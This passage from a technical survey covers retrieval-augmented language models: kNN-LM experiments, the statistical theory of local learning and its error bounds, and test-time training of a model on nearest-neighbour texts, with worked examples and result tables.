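| Last layer, with the best input found | 16.76 |
| Last feed-forward network and last layer, with the best input found | 16.78 |

The last layers can therefore express the better predictions, but the earlier layers don't produce the vectors that would lead to them. Chiang and colleagues do not know why, but they found a clue when they repeated the search with steps a hundred times smaller. The search still reached 16.70 through the last layer alone, but only 19.97 through the feed-forward network. Training may have similar trouble passing corrections back through that network.

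### Irrelevant detail in the training text

Chiang and colleagues then looked for a kind of generalisation that ordinary training handles badly. Text often states a fact alongside irrelevant details, and a model may learn to expect the fact only when those details are present. The researchers call this over-specification.

To test it, they invented a village, Macondo, with 500 parents who each have one to five children. A training sentence reads "Sal Gougis, who used to live in Chichester, is the parent of Montgomery". The test sentence leaves out the clause about Chichester. For a parent with $n$ children, a perfect model would give each child's name a probability of $1/n$.

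At its best point in training on these sentences, GPT-2 XL gave the correct names an average probability (geometric mean) of 6.2%, compared with 38% for a perfect model. Adding a datastore of the training sentences raised GPT-2 XL's average to 8.5%. The improvement was fairly consistent, and a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral showed the same pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo also failed a question-and-answer version of the test, though the researchers could not add a datastore to it.

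The datastore plausibly helps because the vector for "Sal Gougis is the parent of" lies close to the stored vectors for sentences about the same man, whatever else they mention. But Chiang and colleagues do not establish the mechanism, and the datastore closed only about a sixth of the gap to a perfect model, measured in log perplexity. Retrieval therefore helps with over-specification, but over-specification has not been shown to cause much of the gain on ordinary text.

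### Replacing the datastore with a network

The same study tested replacing the datastore with a small network that has one hidden layer and learns to predict each entry's value from its key. The network needs less than 4% of the datastore's storage.

| Test | Model alone | With datastore | With small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macondo | 19.66 | 17.69 | 10.76 |
| WikiText-103 | 20.13 | 16.92 | 18.68 |

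On Wikipedia text, the network achieved 45% of the datastore's gain, close to the result for Xu's second output layer. On the invented village, it did far better than the datastore. The results for both replacements suggest that the model's internal vectors contain information that its final layers don't use, and that retrieval is only one way to extract it.

Later systems train the network that replaces the datastore to match the neighbours' probabilities as well as to predict the next token. Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MLP Memory*, did this for two models with 7 billion parameters and found that training on both targets worked better than training on either alone. Their network has 1 billion parameters and takes up 4 gigabytes, whereas a datastore for the same 5 billion tokens would take up 40 terabytes. It also begins answering 5.6 times sooner than kNN-LM. On five question-answering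 tests, it raised the Mistral model's average score by 12.3% in relative terms.

### Rare words and familiar grammar

Khandelwal and colleagues thought kNN-LM helped most with rare patterns. The neuroscience theory of complementary learning systems gives a reason to expect this. It proposes that the hippocampus quickly stores specific experiences, while the neocortex slowly learns general patterns. When a person has encountered something too rarely to learn the pattern, remembering one similar experience can help.

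In *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, Liu and Kim (2026) used kNN-LM to test this idea on grammar, treating the datastore as the hippocampus and the weights as the neocortex. A model was correct when it gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one, so guessing would score 50%. They tested GPT-2 XL and a 124-million-parameter model trained on 50 million words of the kind young children hear, such as speech addressed to them, stories and subtitles. The table gives the percentage of correct choices without and with retrieval.

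| Construction | Content words | Child-scale model | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | Common | 91 → 90 | 96 → 95 |
| | Rare | 60 → 76 | 71 → 83 |
| Wh-questions | Common | 92 → 88 | 93 → 93 |
| | Rare | 61 → 70 | 69 → 74 |
| Relative clauses | Common | 88 → 89 | 89 → 95 |
| | Rare | 48 → 65 | 41 → 70 |

Retrieval narrowed the gap between common and rare words in every case but did not close it. Shared grammar helped more than shared meaning. Neighbours chosen only for the meaning of their words mostly gave no improvement and often lowered the scores. For rare words, random examples that contained the tested construction helped at least as much as the most similar examples that lacked it. However, the search often failed to find examples containing the construction. When the child-scale model was tested on relative clauses with rare words, only 15% of its neighbours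 contained a relative clause, compared with 70% for GPT-2 XL.

Nishida and colleagues, who also used GPT-2 XL, seem to contradict this. They found that the neighbours gave rare tokens a lower average probability than the model did. For example, "FreeBSD" occurred only six times in the datastore. When it was the correct next token, the model gave it an average probability of 0.320, and the neighbours gave it 0.029. For "song", which occurred 67,141 times, the neighbours' average was higher, at 0.525 compared with the model's 0.421. Rare tokens have few keys, and those keys are scattered among the keys of other tokens, so the search often misses them.

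Nishida and colleagues test whether retrieval predicts a rare word, whereas in the grammar test the rare words are often only context for a choice between two verb forms. A neighbour with the same structure can help with that choice even if it shares none of the rare words.

A lower average probability also need not mean a higher loss, as Nishida and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the model gives two rare tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, and the neighbours give them 0 and 0.4. The neighbours' average is lower, 0.20 against 0.26. But with $\lambda = 0.25$, mixing the two raises the loss on the first token by 0.4 bits and lowers it on the second by 2.5. Their result is good evidence that the search works poorly for rare tokens, but it does not show how much those tokens affect the gain in perplexity.

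Liu and Kim tested three English constructions and no human subjects, so their results show only that a memory for specific examples could make grammar less sensitive to rare words. They do not claim that kNN-LM works like a brain.

### What is unexplained, and what carries over to larger models

Statistical theory gives a general reason to pool similar contexts. Most long contexts occur only once, which is too little data to estimate what comes next. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) builds on this idea and uses bounds on the expected error to guide how much weight similar contexts should receive. Related bounds exist for local learning. But a neural network also pools similar contexts during training, and these arguments don't explain why adding a datastore still improves its predictions so much.

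How the model arranges its vectors may be part of why kNN-LM helps, though ordinary training does not optimise that arrangement for search. *Regularized Training of Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (Ton, Talbott and colleagues, 2021) added a penalty on long vectors during training. A mild penalty barely changed the model's own perplexity, from 18.00 to 17.95, but improved kNN-LM's from 16.09 to 15.89. A stronger penalty improved the model's perplexity to 17.71 but worsened kNN-LM's to 17.46, so a better language model can have vectors that are much worse for retrieval.

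The gain also seems to shrink as models grow. Xu and colleagues added a Wikipedia datastore to four models from the GPT-2 family. It lowered perplexity by 19% for the smallest model (82 million parameters) and by 8% for the largest (774 million). OpenAI had excluded Wikipedia from GPT-2's training data, so part of the improvement came from giving the models new text. The gain from looking up text a model has already trained on may be smaller.

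*Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (2024) found that kNN-LM still lowered the perplexity of base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and could help them on tasks that depend on memory. kNN-LM did not help with reasoning, and some of its correct answers came from chance associations in the neighbours. The datastores held at most 610 million tokens, a tiny fraction of what such models train on. Wei's figures imply about 8 kilobytes per token, so a datastore for a trillion tokens would take some 8,000 terabytes.

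*Memory Decoder at Scale* comes closest to a test at realistic scale. With its memory network, a 410-million-parameter model outperformed one with 12 billion. The network learned to imitate neighbours found among 207 billion tokens of the base models' training text. But it began as a copy of an already trained 6.9-billion-parameter language model and then trained on another 300 billion tokens, so the gain comes from a second, much larger model and more training as well as from the neighbours.

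## Local learning: fitting a simple model around each query

kNN-LM predicts the next token from a weighted average of what followed similar contexts. Local learning goes a step further. It fits a small model to the neighbours of each query, uses that model for a single prediction and then discards it. This can work well when no simple rule fits the whole dataset but a simple rule fits each small part of it. The theory, which statisticians have developed since the 1970s, explains why retrieval depends so heavily on good embeddings. It gives much weaker support to the idea that many local models learn more from the same data than one large model does.

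### From local averages to local lines

In 1977, the statistician Charles Stone proved that suitable averages over nearby examples approach the best possible predictions as the amount of data grows, whatever the data's distribution. kNN-LM computes an average of this general kind.

Local averages go wrong when the neighbours lie mostly to one side of the query. Suppose the true rule is $y = 2x$, the query is $x = 0$, and the nearest examples are at $x = 1$, 2 and 3, with answers 2, 4 and 6. Their average is 4, but the right answer is 0. A straight line through the same three points gives 0 at the query.

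William Cleveland introduced locally weighted regression, which fits such lines, in 1979. For a query $x$, it chooses an intercept $\alpha$ and slopes $\beta$ to minimise

$$\sum_i K\!\left(\frac{\lVert X_i - x\rVert}{h}\right)\big(Y_i - \alpha - \beta^\top (X_i - x)\big)^2.$$

Here $X_i$ and $Y_i$ are the stored inputs and answers, and $K$ is a weight that shrinks with distance. The bandwidth $h$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The prediction is $\alpha$, and each query gets its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Cleveland and Devlin (1988) extended the method to several input variables under the name loess.

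*Local Learning Algorithms* (Bottou and Vapnik, 1992) applied the same idea to machine learning. In *Locally Regularized Learning Systems*, Bottou recalls that local learning reached an error rate of 3.3% on a benchmark of handwritten digits, better than any earlier system, but was quite slow. Three months later, Patrice Simard achieved 2.5% with "tangent distance", a measure of similarity that allows for small shifts and rotations of an image. The choice of similarity measure seems to have mattered at least as much as how the system used the closest images.

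### How large the neighbourhood should be

A wider neighbourhood contains more examples, which helps to average out noise, but a straight line fits it less well. To find the best width, suppose there are $n$ examples, each with an input $X$ of $d$ coordinates and an answer equal to $m(X)$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The function $m$ has bounded second derivatives, so it cannot bend too sharply.

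1. Near the query, $m$ is a straight line plus a curved remainder of order $h^2$. The local fit captures the line, so its systematic error, or bias, is of order $h^2$. The squared bias is of order $h^4$.
2. A ball of radius $h$ has a volume proportional to $h^d$, so it contains a number of examples proportional to $nh^d$. The error due to noise, or variance, is $\sigma^2$ divided by roughly that number.

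The expected squared error is therefore about

$$R(h) = a h^4 + \frac{b}{n h^d},$$

where $a$ depends on how sharply $m$ bends, and $b$ depends on the noise and on how densely the examples cover the space. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$4ah^3 = \frac{db}{nh^{d+1}}, \qquad h = \left(\frac{db}{4an}\right)^{1/(4+d)}.$$

With this bandwidth, both parts of the error are proportional to $n^{-4/(4+d)}$. In *Multivariate Locally Weighted Least Squares Regression*, Ruppert and Wand (1994) rigorously derived the leading bias and variance terms for several input variables.

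With $a = b = d = 1$ and 1,000 examples, the best bandwidth is 0.19 and the error is 0.0066. Halving the bandwidth raises the error to 0.0106, and doubling it raises the error to 0.0236. In practice $a$ and $b$ are unknown. *Nonparametric Regression* (Chen, 2025) describes the usual solution, cross-validation, which tries several bandwidths and keeps the one that best predicts examples left out of the fit.

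Local lines are close to the best any method can do under these assumptions. *Nonparametric Regression* (Tibshirani and Wasserman, 2019) cites a result by Jianqing Fan which implies that, with enough data, the worst-case error of local lines at a point is at most about 25% above the lowest achievable.

### The cost of dimension

Since the error is proportional to $n^{-4/(4+d)}$, halving it takes $2^{(4+d)/4}$ times as much data. The last column of this table shows how far a neighbourhood must extend along each coordinate to contain 1% of the data, if the data fill a cube evenly and the neighbourhood is a smaller cube.

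| Dimensions | Data needed to halve the error | Share of each coordinate's range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 times as much | 1% |
| 5 | 4.8 times | 40% |
| 10 | 11 times | 63% |
| 20 | 64 times | 79% |
| 100 | 67 million times | 95% |

In 20 dimensions, the nearest 1% of examples spans almost four fifths of the range of every coordinate. A neighbourhood that wide isn't local in any useful sense, and a linear model is unlikely to fit it.

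This problem, known as the curse of dimensionality, also affects non-local methods. Tibshirani and Wasserman note that no method can improve on the rate $n^{-4/(4+d)}$ for every function with bounded second derivatives. The same limit applies to a neural network trained on the whole dataset, so when a network predicts well from thousands of input variables, the task must have structure beyond this smoothness.

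In one kind of structure, the inputs vary in far fewer ways than they have coordinates. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, but photographs of a single cup on a table differ mainly in the camera's position and the lighting. Tibshirani and Wasserman show that if the inputs lie on a smooth surface of $r$ dimensions, the error rate of local averages depends on $r$ instead of $d$.

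Even then, raw pixels give a poor measure of distance. Moving the cup slightly to the left changes many pixel values but not the right answer, "cup". A learned embedding can discard such differences and place inputs with the same answer close together. Discarding these differences reduces the number of directions in which the data vary. If the answer also changes more gradually across the embedding than across the pixels, $a$ gets smaller too, and wider neighbourhoods become usable. An embedding may still have hundreds of coordinates, but they do little harm if the data vary in only a few directions.

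Much of the learning therefore happens in training the model that produces the embedding, usually on a large dataset, so successful local methods for images or text are rarely entirely local.

### Local empirical risk minimisation

Basu and colleagues extended the theory from lines to other kinds of model, and from numerical answers to classification. They start from an assumption called local regularity. Let $\mathbb{E}_{x,r}$ be the average over all possible examples within distance $r$ of $x$, and let $\ell$ be the loss. For every $x$, there has to be a simple class of functions $\mathcal{F}^x$ that does nearly as well in that neighbourhood as a much larger class $\mathcal{F}^{\text{global}}$:

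$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}^x} \mathbb{E}_{x,r}[\ell(f)] \;\le\; \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}^{\text{global}}} \mathbb{E}_{x,r}[\ell(f)] + \varepsilon_{\mathcal{X}}.$$

A rule for the whole dataset may need hundreds of features even though only a few of them matter near any one query. Basu and colleagues compare fitting a simple model around the query to reading a few answers on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, which can solve a problem much faster than learning how the whole system works.

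Different queries may need different simple classes, but the algorithm uses a single class $\mathcal{F}^{\text{loc}}$ for all of them. This adds at most $\varepsilon_{\text{loc}}$ to the loss. For each query, the algorithm then does the following:

1. Retrieve the training examples within distance $r$.
2. Choose the function in $\mathcal{F}^{\text{loc}}$ with the lowest average loss on those examples.
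3. Apply that function to the query.

Fitting a model by minimising its average loss on training data is called empirical risk minimisation, so this is local empirical risk minimisation. Vapnik and Bottou (1993) had already developed a general theory of local risk minimisation in *Local Algorithms for Pattern Recognition and Dependencies Estimation*. The newer analysis gives an explicit bound for a finite number of examples and shows how that bound depends on the radius.

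### The bound, term by term

Let $\hat f^X$ be the function fitted around a random query $X$, and let $f^*$ be the best function in the global class. Theorem 3.4 bounds the expected extra loss of the local method:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat f^X) - \ell(f^*)\big] \le\; & \underbrace{\varepsilon_{\mathcal{X}} + \varepsilon_{\text{loc}}}_{\text{I}} + \underbrace{M_r(L_{\text{loc}}) + M_r(L_{\text{global}})}_{\text{II}} \\
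& + \underbrace{2\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{R}] + 5M_r(L_{\text{loc}})\sqrt{\tfrac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{N}} + 4\delta L_\ell F\Big(2+\sqrt{2\ln(4/\delta)}\Big)}_{\text{III}}
\end{aligned}
$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $N$ is a number of neighbours that all but a fraction $\delta$ of queries have.
- $\mathfrak{R}$ is the Rademacher complexity of the local class, which measures how well its functions can fit random noise on the retrieved examples.
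- $L_{\text{loc}}$ and $L_{\text{global}}$ limit how fast the functions in each class can change as the input changes, and $L_\ell$ does the same for the loss as the scores change.
- $F$ is the largest score that a local function can give.

Each part of the bound responds differently to a larger radius:

| Part | Source of error | As the radius grows |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon_{\mathcal{X}} + \varepsilon_{\text{loc}}$ | The local class is too simple for the neighbourhood | Usually rises |
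| $M_r(L_{\text{loc}}) + M_r(L_{\text{global}})$ | The query differs from its neighbours | Rises at least in proportion to $r$ |
| $2\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{R}]$ | The fit follows noise in a small sample | Falls, typically as $1/\sqrt{N}$ |
| The term with $5M_r$ | The neighbours' average loss varies by chance | Falls in more than two dimensions if the data are evenly spread |
| The term with $4\delta$ | Some queries have fewer than $N$ neighbours | Stays the same for a fixed $\delta$ |

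The quantity $M_r$ is

$$M_r(L) = 2L_\ell\Big(Lr + \big(\max\{Lr, 2F\} - Lr\big)\,c\,(2L_{\text{true}}r)^{\alpha}\Big),$$

with $F$ now the largest score in whichever class the term refers to. Its first part covers ordinary queries. Within distance $r$, a score can change by at most $Lr$, so the loss at the query is close to the loss at its neighbours. The second part covers queries near the boundary between two classes, where a neighbour may have a different label. If the true scoring rule changes no faster than $L_{\text{true}}$, this can only happen when the correct class leads by less than $2L_{\text{true}}r$. The theorem assumes that at most a share $c(2L_{\text{true}}r)^\alpha$ of queries are that close to a tie.

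Choosing the radius involves the same trade-off as in local linear regression. A smaller radius reduces terms I and II but increases term III.

Some of the assumptions are strong. The true rule must label every example correctly, so the labels contain no noise. The number of neighbours must also be independent of how close the query is to a class boundary, but in real data, unusual inputs tend both to have few neighbours and to be hard to classify.

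The bound also does little to explain why fitting a model should be better than averaging the neighbours' answers. If $N$ is proportional to $nr^d$ and $\alpha$ is at least 1, term II grows as $r$ and term III shrinks as $1/\sqrt{nr^d}$. The best radius balances them, and the bound then falls as $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, apart from logarithmic factors. *How Local Should a Learning Method Be?* (Zakai and Ritov, 2008) derives the same rate for plain local averages of a function with limited slope. Local lines converge faster because they cancel the slope of the function, an effect that term II does not include.

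### Adding a representation learned from all the data

A purely local method has few nearby examples to learn from where the training data is sparse, so Basu and colleagues describe a two-stage version. The first stage uses the whole training set to learn a representation $\Phi$, which turns each input into a vector. The second stage retrieves neighbours as before and fits a simple function $g$, such as a linear classifier, to their vectors. The prediction for an input $x$ is $g(\Phi(x))$. A good representation may allow an even simpler local function, and it can apply patterns learned from well-covered regions to sparse ones.

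The proof is harder when the representation was trained on the neighbours, because they are then no longer fresh data. Basu and colleagues assume that replacing one training example moves any vector by at most $\Delta$. With $k$ neighbours, the bound on the gap between training and test loss then includes a term proportional to $\Delta\sqrt{k}$. This term is small only if the representation is very stable. With 10,000 neighbours, for example, $\Delta$ has to be well below 0.01. If the representation is trained on separate data, the term vanishes because $\Delta$ is zero.

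The bound covers only this gap, and Basu and colleagues do not prove that a global representation improves the final predictions. They separately bound the error of a single model that takes both the query and its neighbours as input, which is closer to how language models use retrieved text.

### From artificial clusters to ImageNet

The first experiment matches the theory closely. Basu and colleagues generated 10,000 points in 10 dimensions, grouped into 100 clusters, each with its own linear boundary between two classes. They compared linear classifiers, support vector machines and small neural networks, each fitted either once to all the data or separately around each query. (A support vector machine finds a boundary that keeps the classes as far apart as possible.) The second experiment used 10,000 photographs of cats and dogs and measured the distance between photographs directly from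 their pixels.

In both experiments, local fitting did worse with very few neighbours, because the fits followed noise, and with very many, because the local model was too simple. Large neighbourhoods worsened the linear classifier's results the most. The bound predicts this pattern, although the artificial data were designed to have the required structure.

The third experiment used ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The local model was MobileNetV3, a network with only 4 million parameters that had already been trained on all of ImageNet. For each test photograph, the system retrieved similar training photographs and trained the network further on them before it gave an answer. Language models can also be trained briefly on retrieved text that is similar to the query.

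| System | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 4 million | 65.80% |
| MobileNetV3 with local fitting | 4 million | 82.78% |
| ViT-G/14, the best published single model at the time | 1.84 billion | 90.45% |

Local fitting closed about two thirds of the gap to a model with 460 times as many parameters. The result comes from a single run because the experiment took so much computation.

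However, the system found its neighbours with ALIGN, a separate Google model trained on images and text from the web. The small network is trained on the labelled photographs that ALIGN retrieves, and their labels can reveal much of the answer. Suppose MobileNetV3 cannot distinguish a Norwich terrier from several similar breeds. For a test photograph of a Norwich terrier, ALIGN returns 50 photographs, 40 of them labelled "Norwich terrier". A program that ignored the test photograph and chose the most common label would be right. Training the network on those 50 photographs pushes it towards the same answer.

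Basu and colleagues report that even the simplest linear model outperforms MobileNetV3 when it works from ALIGN's features instead of pixels, so those features alone can account for at least part of the 17-point gain. The comparison with an unaided MobileNetV3 does not separate the effect of local fitting from that of a much better representation. Comparing the fitted network with a simple vote among the same neighbours would measure what local fitting adds. The figure of 4 million parameters excludes ALIGN and the stored photographs.

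### One hundred regions

A simple example shows what local learning can and cannot gain without an outside model. Suppose 10,000 points fall into 100 regions of 100 points each. Every point has four input coordinates, and its answer is a linear function of them plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The linear function differs from region to region and has five parameters, four slopes and an intercept.

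If least squares fits $p$ parameters to $m$ points, the noise adds an average squared error of

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{p}{m}$$

to the fitted values. This is because the noise has $m$ independent directions, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and the fit absorbs the noise in $p$ of them. The rest of the error, the approximation error, depends on whether the model can express the true rules.

| Model | Parameters | Points used | Estimation error | Approximation error |
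|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear rule for all regions | 5 | 10,000 | $0.0005\sigma^2$ | Probably large |
| One model with 100 linear rules | 500 | 10,000 | $0.05\sigma^2$ | None |
| Local rule, exactly one region | 5 | 100 | $0.05\sigma^2$ | None |
| Local rule, 20 neighbours in one region | 5 | 20 | $0.25\sigma^2$ | None |
| Local rule, 400 neighbours from four regions | 5 | 400 | $0.0125\sigma^2$ | Probably large |

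The correct global model and the best local one make identical predictions, and so have the same estimation error, because fitting 100 separate rules at once amounts to solving 100 separate problems. Each local rule has a hundredth of the global model's parameters and is fitted to a hundredth of the data.

A local learner never has to represent all the regions at once. A parametric model with only 50 parameters could not express 100 unrelated linear rules, but a local learner can fit them one at a time, using five parameters each. However, it has to keep the data, which at five numbers per point comes to 50,000 numbers, a hundred times as many as the correct global model needs. Local learning therefore makes most sense when storage is cheap and the model is underparameterised, meaning too small to fit the whole distribution.

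The example assumes that the global model is given the boundaries between regions and that the local learner's neighbours all come from the right region. If the boundaries are not given, a global model has to learn them too, which takes more parameters and more data. A local learner can avoid learning them if its distance measure already separates the regions, as ALIGN's features might separate breeds of dog. That would give the local learner a statistical advantage, but the advantage would come from the information in the distance measure.

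Basu and colleagues make a stronger argument for local learning, though their theorem makes an advantage plausible only in some settings and does not prove one. They reason that a global class able to fit the entire dataset must be complex and therefore has a large bound on its generalisation error, so a simple local class can outperform it. This reasoning compares upper bounds, and the class with the larger bound can still have the smaller error. If one proof shows that the local error is at most 0.2 and another shows that the global error is at most 0.5, the global error could still be 0.1. The argument also has to allow for the smaller number of examples in each local fit, which exactly cancels the benefit of simplicity in the case of the 100 regions.

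### The case for a global component

In many real tasks, distant regions share structure that a purely local learner cannot use. Suppose the 100 linear rules have the same four slopes and differ only in their intercepts. A global model that uses the shared slopes needs 4 + 100 = 104 parameters, so its estimation error is $0.0104\sigma^2$. The local learner still estimates the slopes afresh from 100 points, so its error stays at $0.05\sigma^2$, almost five times as high.

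Zakai and Ritov studied how local a good method should be. They wanted to explain why support vector machines, which fit one boundary to the whole training set, tend to outperform nearest-neighbour methods. They began with consistency, the property that predictions approach the best possible ones as data accumulate, whatever the distribution. Their first theorem shows that a method is consistent exactly when it has two properties:

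- Its prediction at a point depends mainly on nearby examples, so changing the labels of distant ones hardly matters in the end.
- It gets the overall average and spread of the answers roughly right, at least on easy tasks.

Every consistent method, including a suitable support vector machine, must behave locally once it has enough data, because two distributions can be identical except in one tiny region. A method that is right for both must rely on the examples from that region over all others. A follow-up, *Consistency and Localizability* (Zakai and Ritov, 2009), showed that a consistent method gives nearly the same prediction at a point when trained on only the nearby part of a large training set. *Universal Consistency of Localized Versions of Regularized Kernel Methods* (Hable, 2013) studied support vector machines trained on only the $k$ nearest neighbours of each query. These had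 already done well in simulations and on real data.

The second result from 2008 concerns strictly local methods, such as nearest-neighbour averages, in which labels outside a shrinking radius almost never affect the prediction. In a simple setting with one input between 0 and 1 and two labels, Zakai and Ritov proved that for any sensible strictly local method there is another that eventually has a lower error on every distribution they consider.

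Their improved method makes the same prediction as the original except in one unusual case. If all the points within the radius $R$ of the query have one label, and all the points between $R$ and $\sqrt{R}$ away have the other, the improved method reverses the original prediction. The larger, outer group is better evidence because the probability of each label changes only gradually.

The proof is valid, but the improvement can be tiny. With 1,000 evenly spread points and $R = 0.01$, about 20 points lie within $R$ of the query, and about 180 lie between $R$ and $\sqrt{R} = 0.1$. If each nearby point has a 75% chance of being positive, the chance that the 20 closest are all negative and the other 180 all positive is $0.25^{20} \times 0.75^{180}$, which is less than $10^{-34}$.

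The improved method is also strictly local, with a radius of $\sqrt{R}$ instead of $R$. The proof shows that it helps to sometimes look a little further, but it does not alone show that a global component is necessary. Zakai and Ritov point out that repeating the step could lead to a method that is no longer strictly local. They also accept that they have not proved that strict locality explains the weaker results of nearest-neighbour methods. Basu and colleagues cite this work for the broader claim that some model with a global component is always preferable to a purely local one, which is more than the proof shows.

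Zakai and Ritov note that plain local averages can already achieve the best possible rate, so a global component may improve only the constant factor. That factor can still matter a great deal when data is limited, as the fivefold difference in the example with shared slopes shows.

### Learning which items to retrieve

Basu and colleagues' first theory took the measure of distance as given. Basu, Rawat and Zaheer (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-dependent Retrieval-Augmented Models*, treat it as something the system learns, and call a learned or specialised measure critical for good performance in practice. The retrieved items no longer have to be labelled examples. They can be any useful evidence, such as passages from Wikipedia, and a second model, the predictor, reads them together with the query. The new bound splits the extra loss into three parts:

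- Generalisation error comes from training both models on a limited sample. It depends only logarithmically on the size of the datastore.
- Retriever error is the extra loss from choosing items other than those that would help the predictor most.
- Predictor error is what remains even with the best item. It can shrink as the datastore grows, provided that the new items make better evidence available.

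According to the theory, retrieval improves the bound only if the answer is a much smoother function of the query and the retrieved item together than of the query alone. Smoothness here means roughly the number of times a function can be differentiated. The extra smoothness is needed because the retrieved item gives the predictor more inputs, which normally makes learning harder.

For example, suppose queries and items have 10 coordinates each, and the answer has smoothness 1 as a function of the query. Without retrieval, the bound falls as $n^{-1/12}$, so halving it takes 4,096 times as much data. With retrieval, suppose the answer has smoothness 4 as a function of query and item together, the function the retriever has to learn has smoothness 6, and the datastore is large enough. The bound then falls as $n^{-1/7}$, so halving it takes 128 times as much data. If those smoothness values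 were 2 and 3 instead, the advantage would disappear. This again compares upper bounds, but the benefit is plausible because a complicated question may reduce to finding the relevant words when the right passage is at hand.

This retriever, like REALM's, learns without labelled passages, but it uses a different loss. REALM takes the logarithm of the average probability of the right answer, whereas Basu and colleagues average the losses on the individual passages. Averaging the losses penalises the retriever more for giving weight to useless passages. In the earlier example with three passages about Antwerp and Paris, REALM's loss would be 1.5 bits and the average loss would be 2.1 bits, most of it from the passage about Paris.

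They tested this method on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, with Wikipedia as the datastore. The scores are percentages of exactly correct answers with the largest retriever tested.

| Training | Natural Questions, small predictor | Natural Questions, large predictor | TriviaQA, small predictor | TriviaQA, large predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 19.6 | 29.1 | 17.9 | 28.0 |
| Fixed retriever | 28.3 | 37.8 | 38.8 | 49.7 |
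| Trained retriever, fixed predictor | 37.9 | 45.0 | 54.4 | 60.3 |
| Both trained together | 40.1 | 46.4 | 56.0 | 62.4 |

Training the retriever added 7 to 16 points over a fixed retriever. On Natural Questions, this was about as much as the fixed retriever had added over no retrieval. Training both models together added only another 1 to 2 points. These results support the argument that the measure of similarity is crucial, but they don't test local learning in the original sense, because the system fits no new model to the neighbours. Part of the gain over the model without retrieval also comes from access to the information in Wikipedia.

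A better retriever could also make up for a smaller predictor. On Natural Questions, the small predictor with the large retriever scored 40.1 and processed about 800 questions per second, while the large predictor with the small retriever scored 38.8 and processed 135.

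## Training briefly on the neighbours of a test input

Test-time training on neighbours is a form of local learning that starts from a trained model. It trains the model a little further on stored examples that resemble the current input, makes one prediction and then restores the original weights. Basu and colleagues did this with photographs, but they used a much stronger outside model to choose the neighbours. Later experiments without a stronger model's help found large gains on text, partly because the neighbours contained new information. On standard image tests, where the neighbours added no new information, the gains were about a point or less. The leading explanation is that a model has too few dimensions to handle all its concepts correctly at once, but enough to handle the few that matter near one input. The image results fit this explanation but don't rule out simpler ones.

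### Retrieve, train, predict, reset

Hardt and Sun (2023), in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, used the training set of the Pile as their datastore. It holds 210 million texts, or 1.3 terabytes. For each test text, their system does the following:

1. It computes an embedding of the text and retrieves the 50 stored texts with the closest embeddings.
2. It takes one gradient step on each neighbour, starting with the closest. This is the same small shift of the weights as in ordinary training.
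3. It scores the test text with the new weights.
4. It restores the original weights.

If $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, $z_i$ for the $i$-th neighbour and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, the second step is, in its simplest form,

$$\theta_i = \theta_{i-1} - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_{i-1}; z_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, 50,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of each shift. The neighbours never enter the model's input and affect the prediction only through the weights. The method therefore works with an ordinary model that has had no practice in reading retrieved passages.

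Training from the farthest neighbour to the closest did significantly worse than training from the closest to the farthest, even though ending on the closest neighbour gives the model no time to forget it. Hardt and Sun suggest that the first step has the largest effect, so it should use the best example.

### Gains on the Pile

The table gives results in bits per byte (lower is better) for GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. In the third column, the neighbours are in the prompt and the weights stay fixed.

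| Type of text | No retrieval | Neighbours in the prompt | Trained on neighbours | Change from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the Pile | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.85 | −21% |
| GitHub code | 1.95 | 1.88 | 0.51 | −74% |
| Enron emails | 1.44 | 1.28 | 0.72 | −50% |
| European Parliament | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.15 | −41% |
| Wikipedia | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.81 | −17% |
| Web pages | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.88 | −8% |
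| BookCorpus2 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.00 | +4% |

Much of this gain comes from training on kinds of text that were new to the model. GPT-2 had trained on web text but not on most of the Pile's other sources, and it gained far more on code than on web pages. Test-time training closed most of the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a model nearly twice as large that had trained on the whole Pile. A few minutes of training on the right code can apparently replace a lot of general training on code, but this doesn't show that a model benefits from retrieving text it has already trained on.

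The search also used the full test text as its query, including the words the model was about to predict. To check whether this leak affected the results, Hardt and Sun searched with the first half of each text and scored only the second. For the smallest GPT-2, the loss after training was 83% of the original loss, compared with 82% in the main test, so the leak mattered little. Copying is harder to exclude, because about 4% of a sample of validation texts had a nearly exact match in the datastore.

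The comparison is unfair to prompting, because GPT-2 can read only about 1,000 tokens at once and most of the 50 neighbours did not fit. A follow-up study with newer models still found that training on the neighbours did at least as well as putting them in the prompt, and over 25% better on mathematics and code.

### Informative neighbours

The follow-up, *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues, 2024), starts from a weakness of nearest-neighbour search: the closest texts often repeat one another. Suppose the query is "When did Antwerp host the Olympics, and which river is it on?", and that two passages give the year and a third names the river. Let the query's embedding be (0.8, 0.6), with (1, 0) for both year passages and (0, 1) for the river passage. The similarities are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, so a search for two neighbours returns both year passages and misses the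 one about the river.

Their method, SIFT, instead picks the passages that most reduce an estimate of the uncertainty about the answer:

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1} \mathbf{k}.$$

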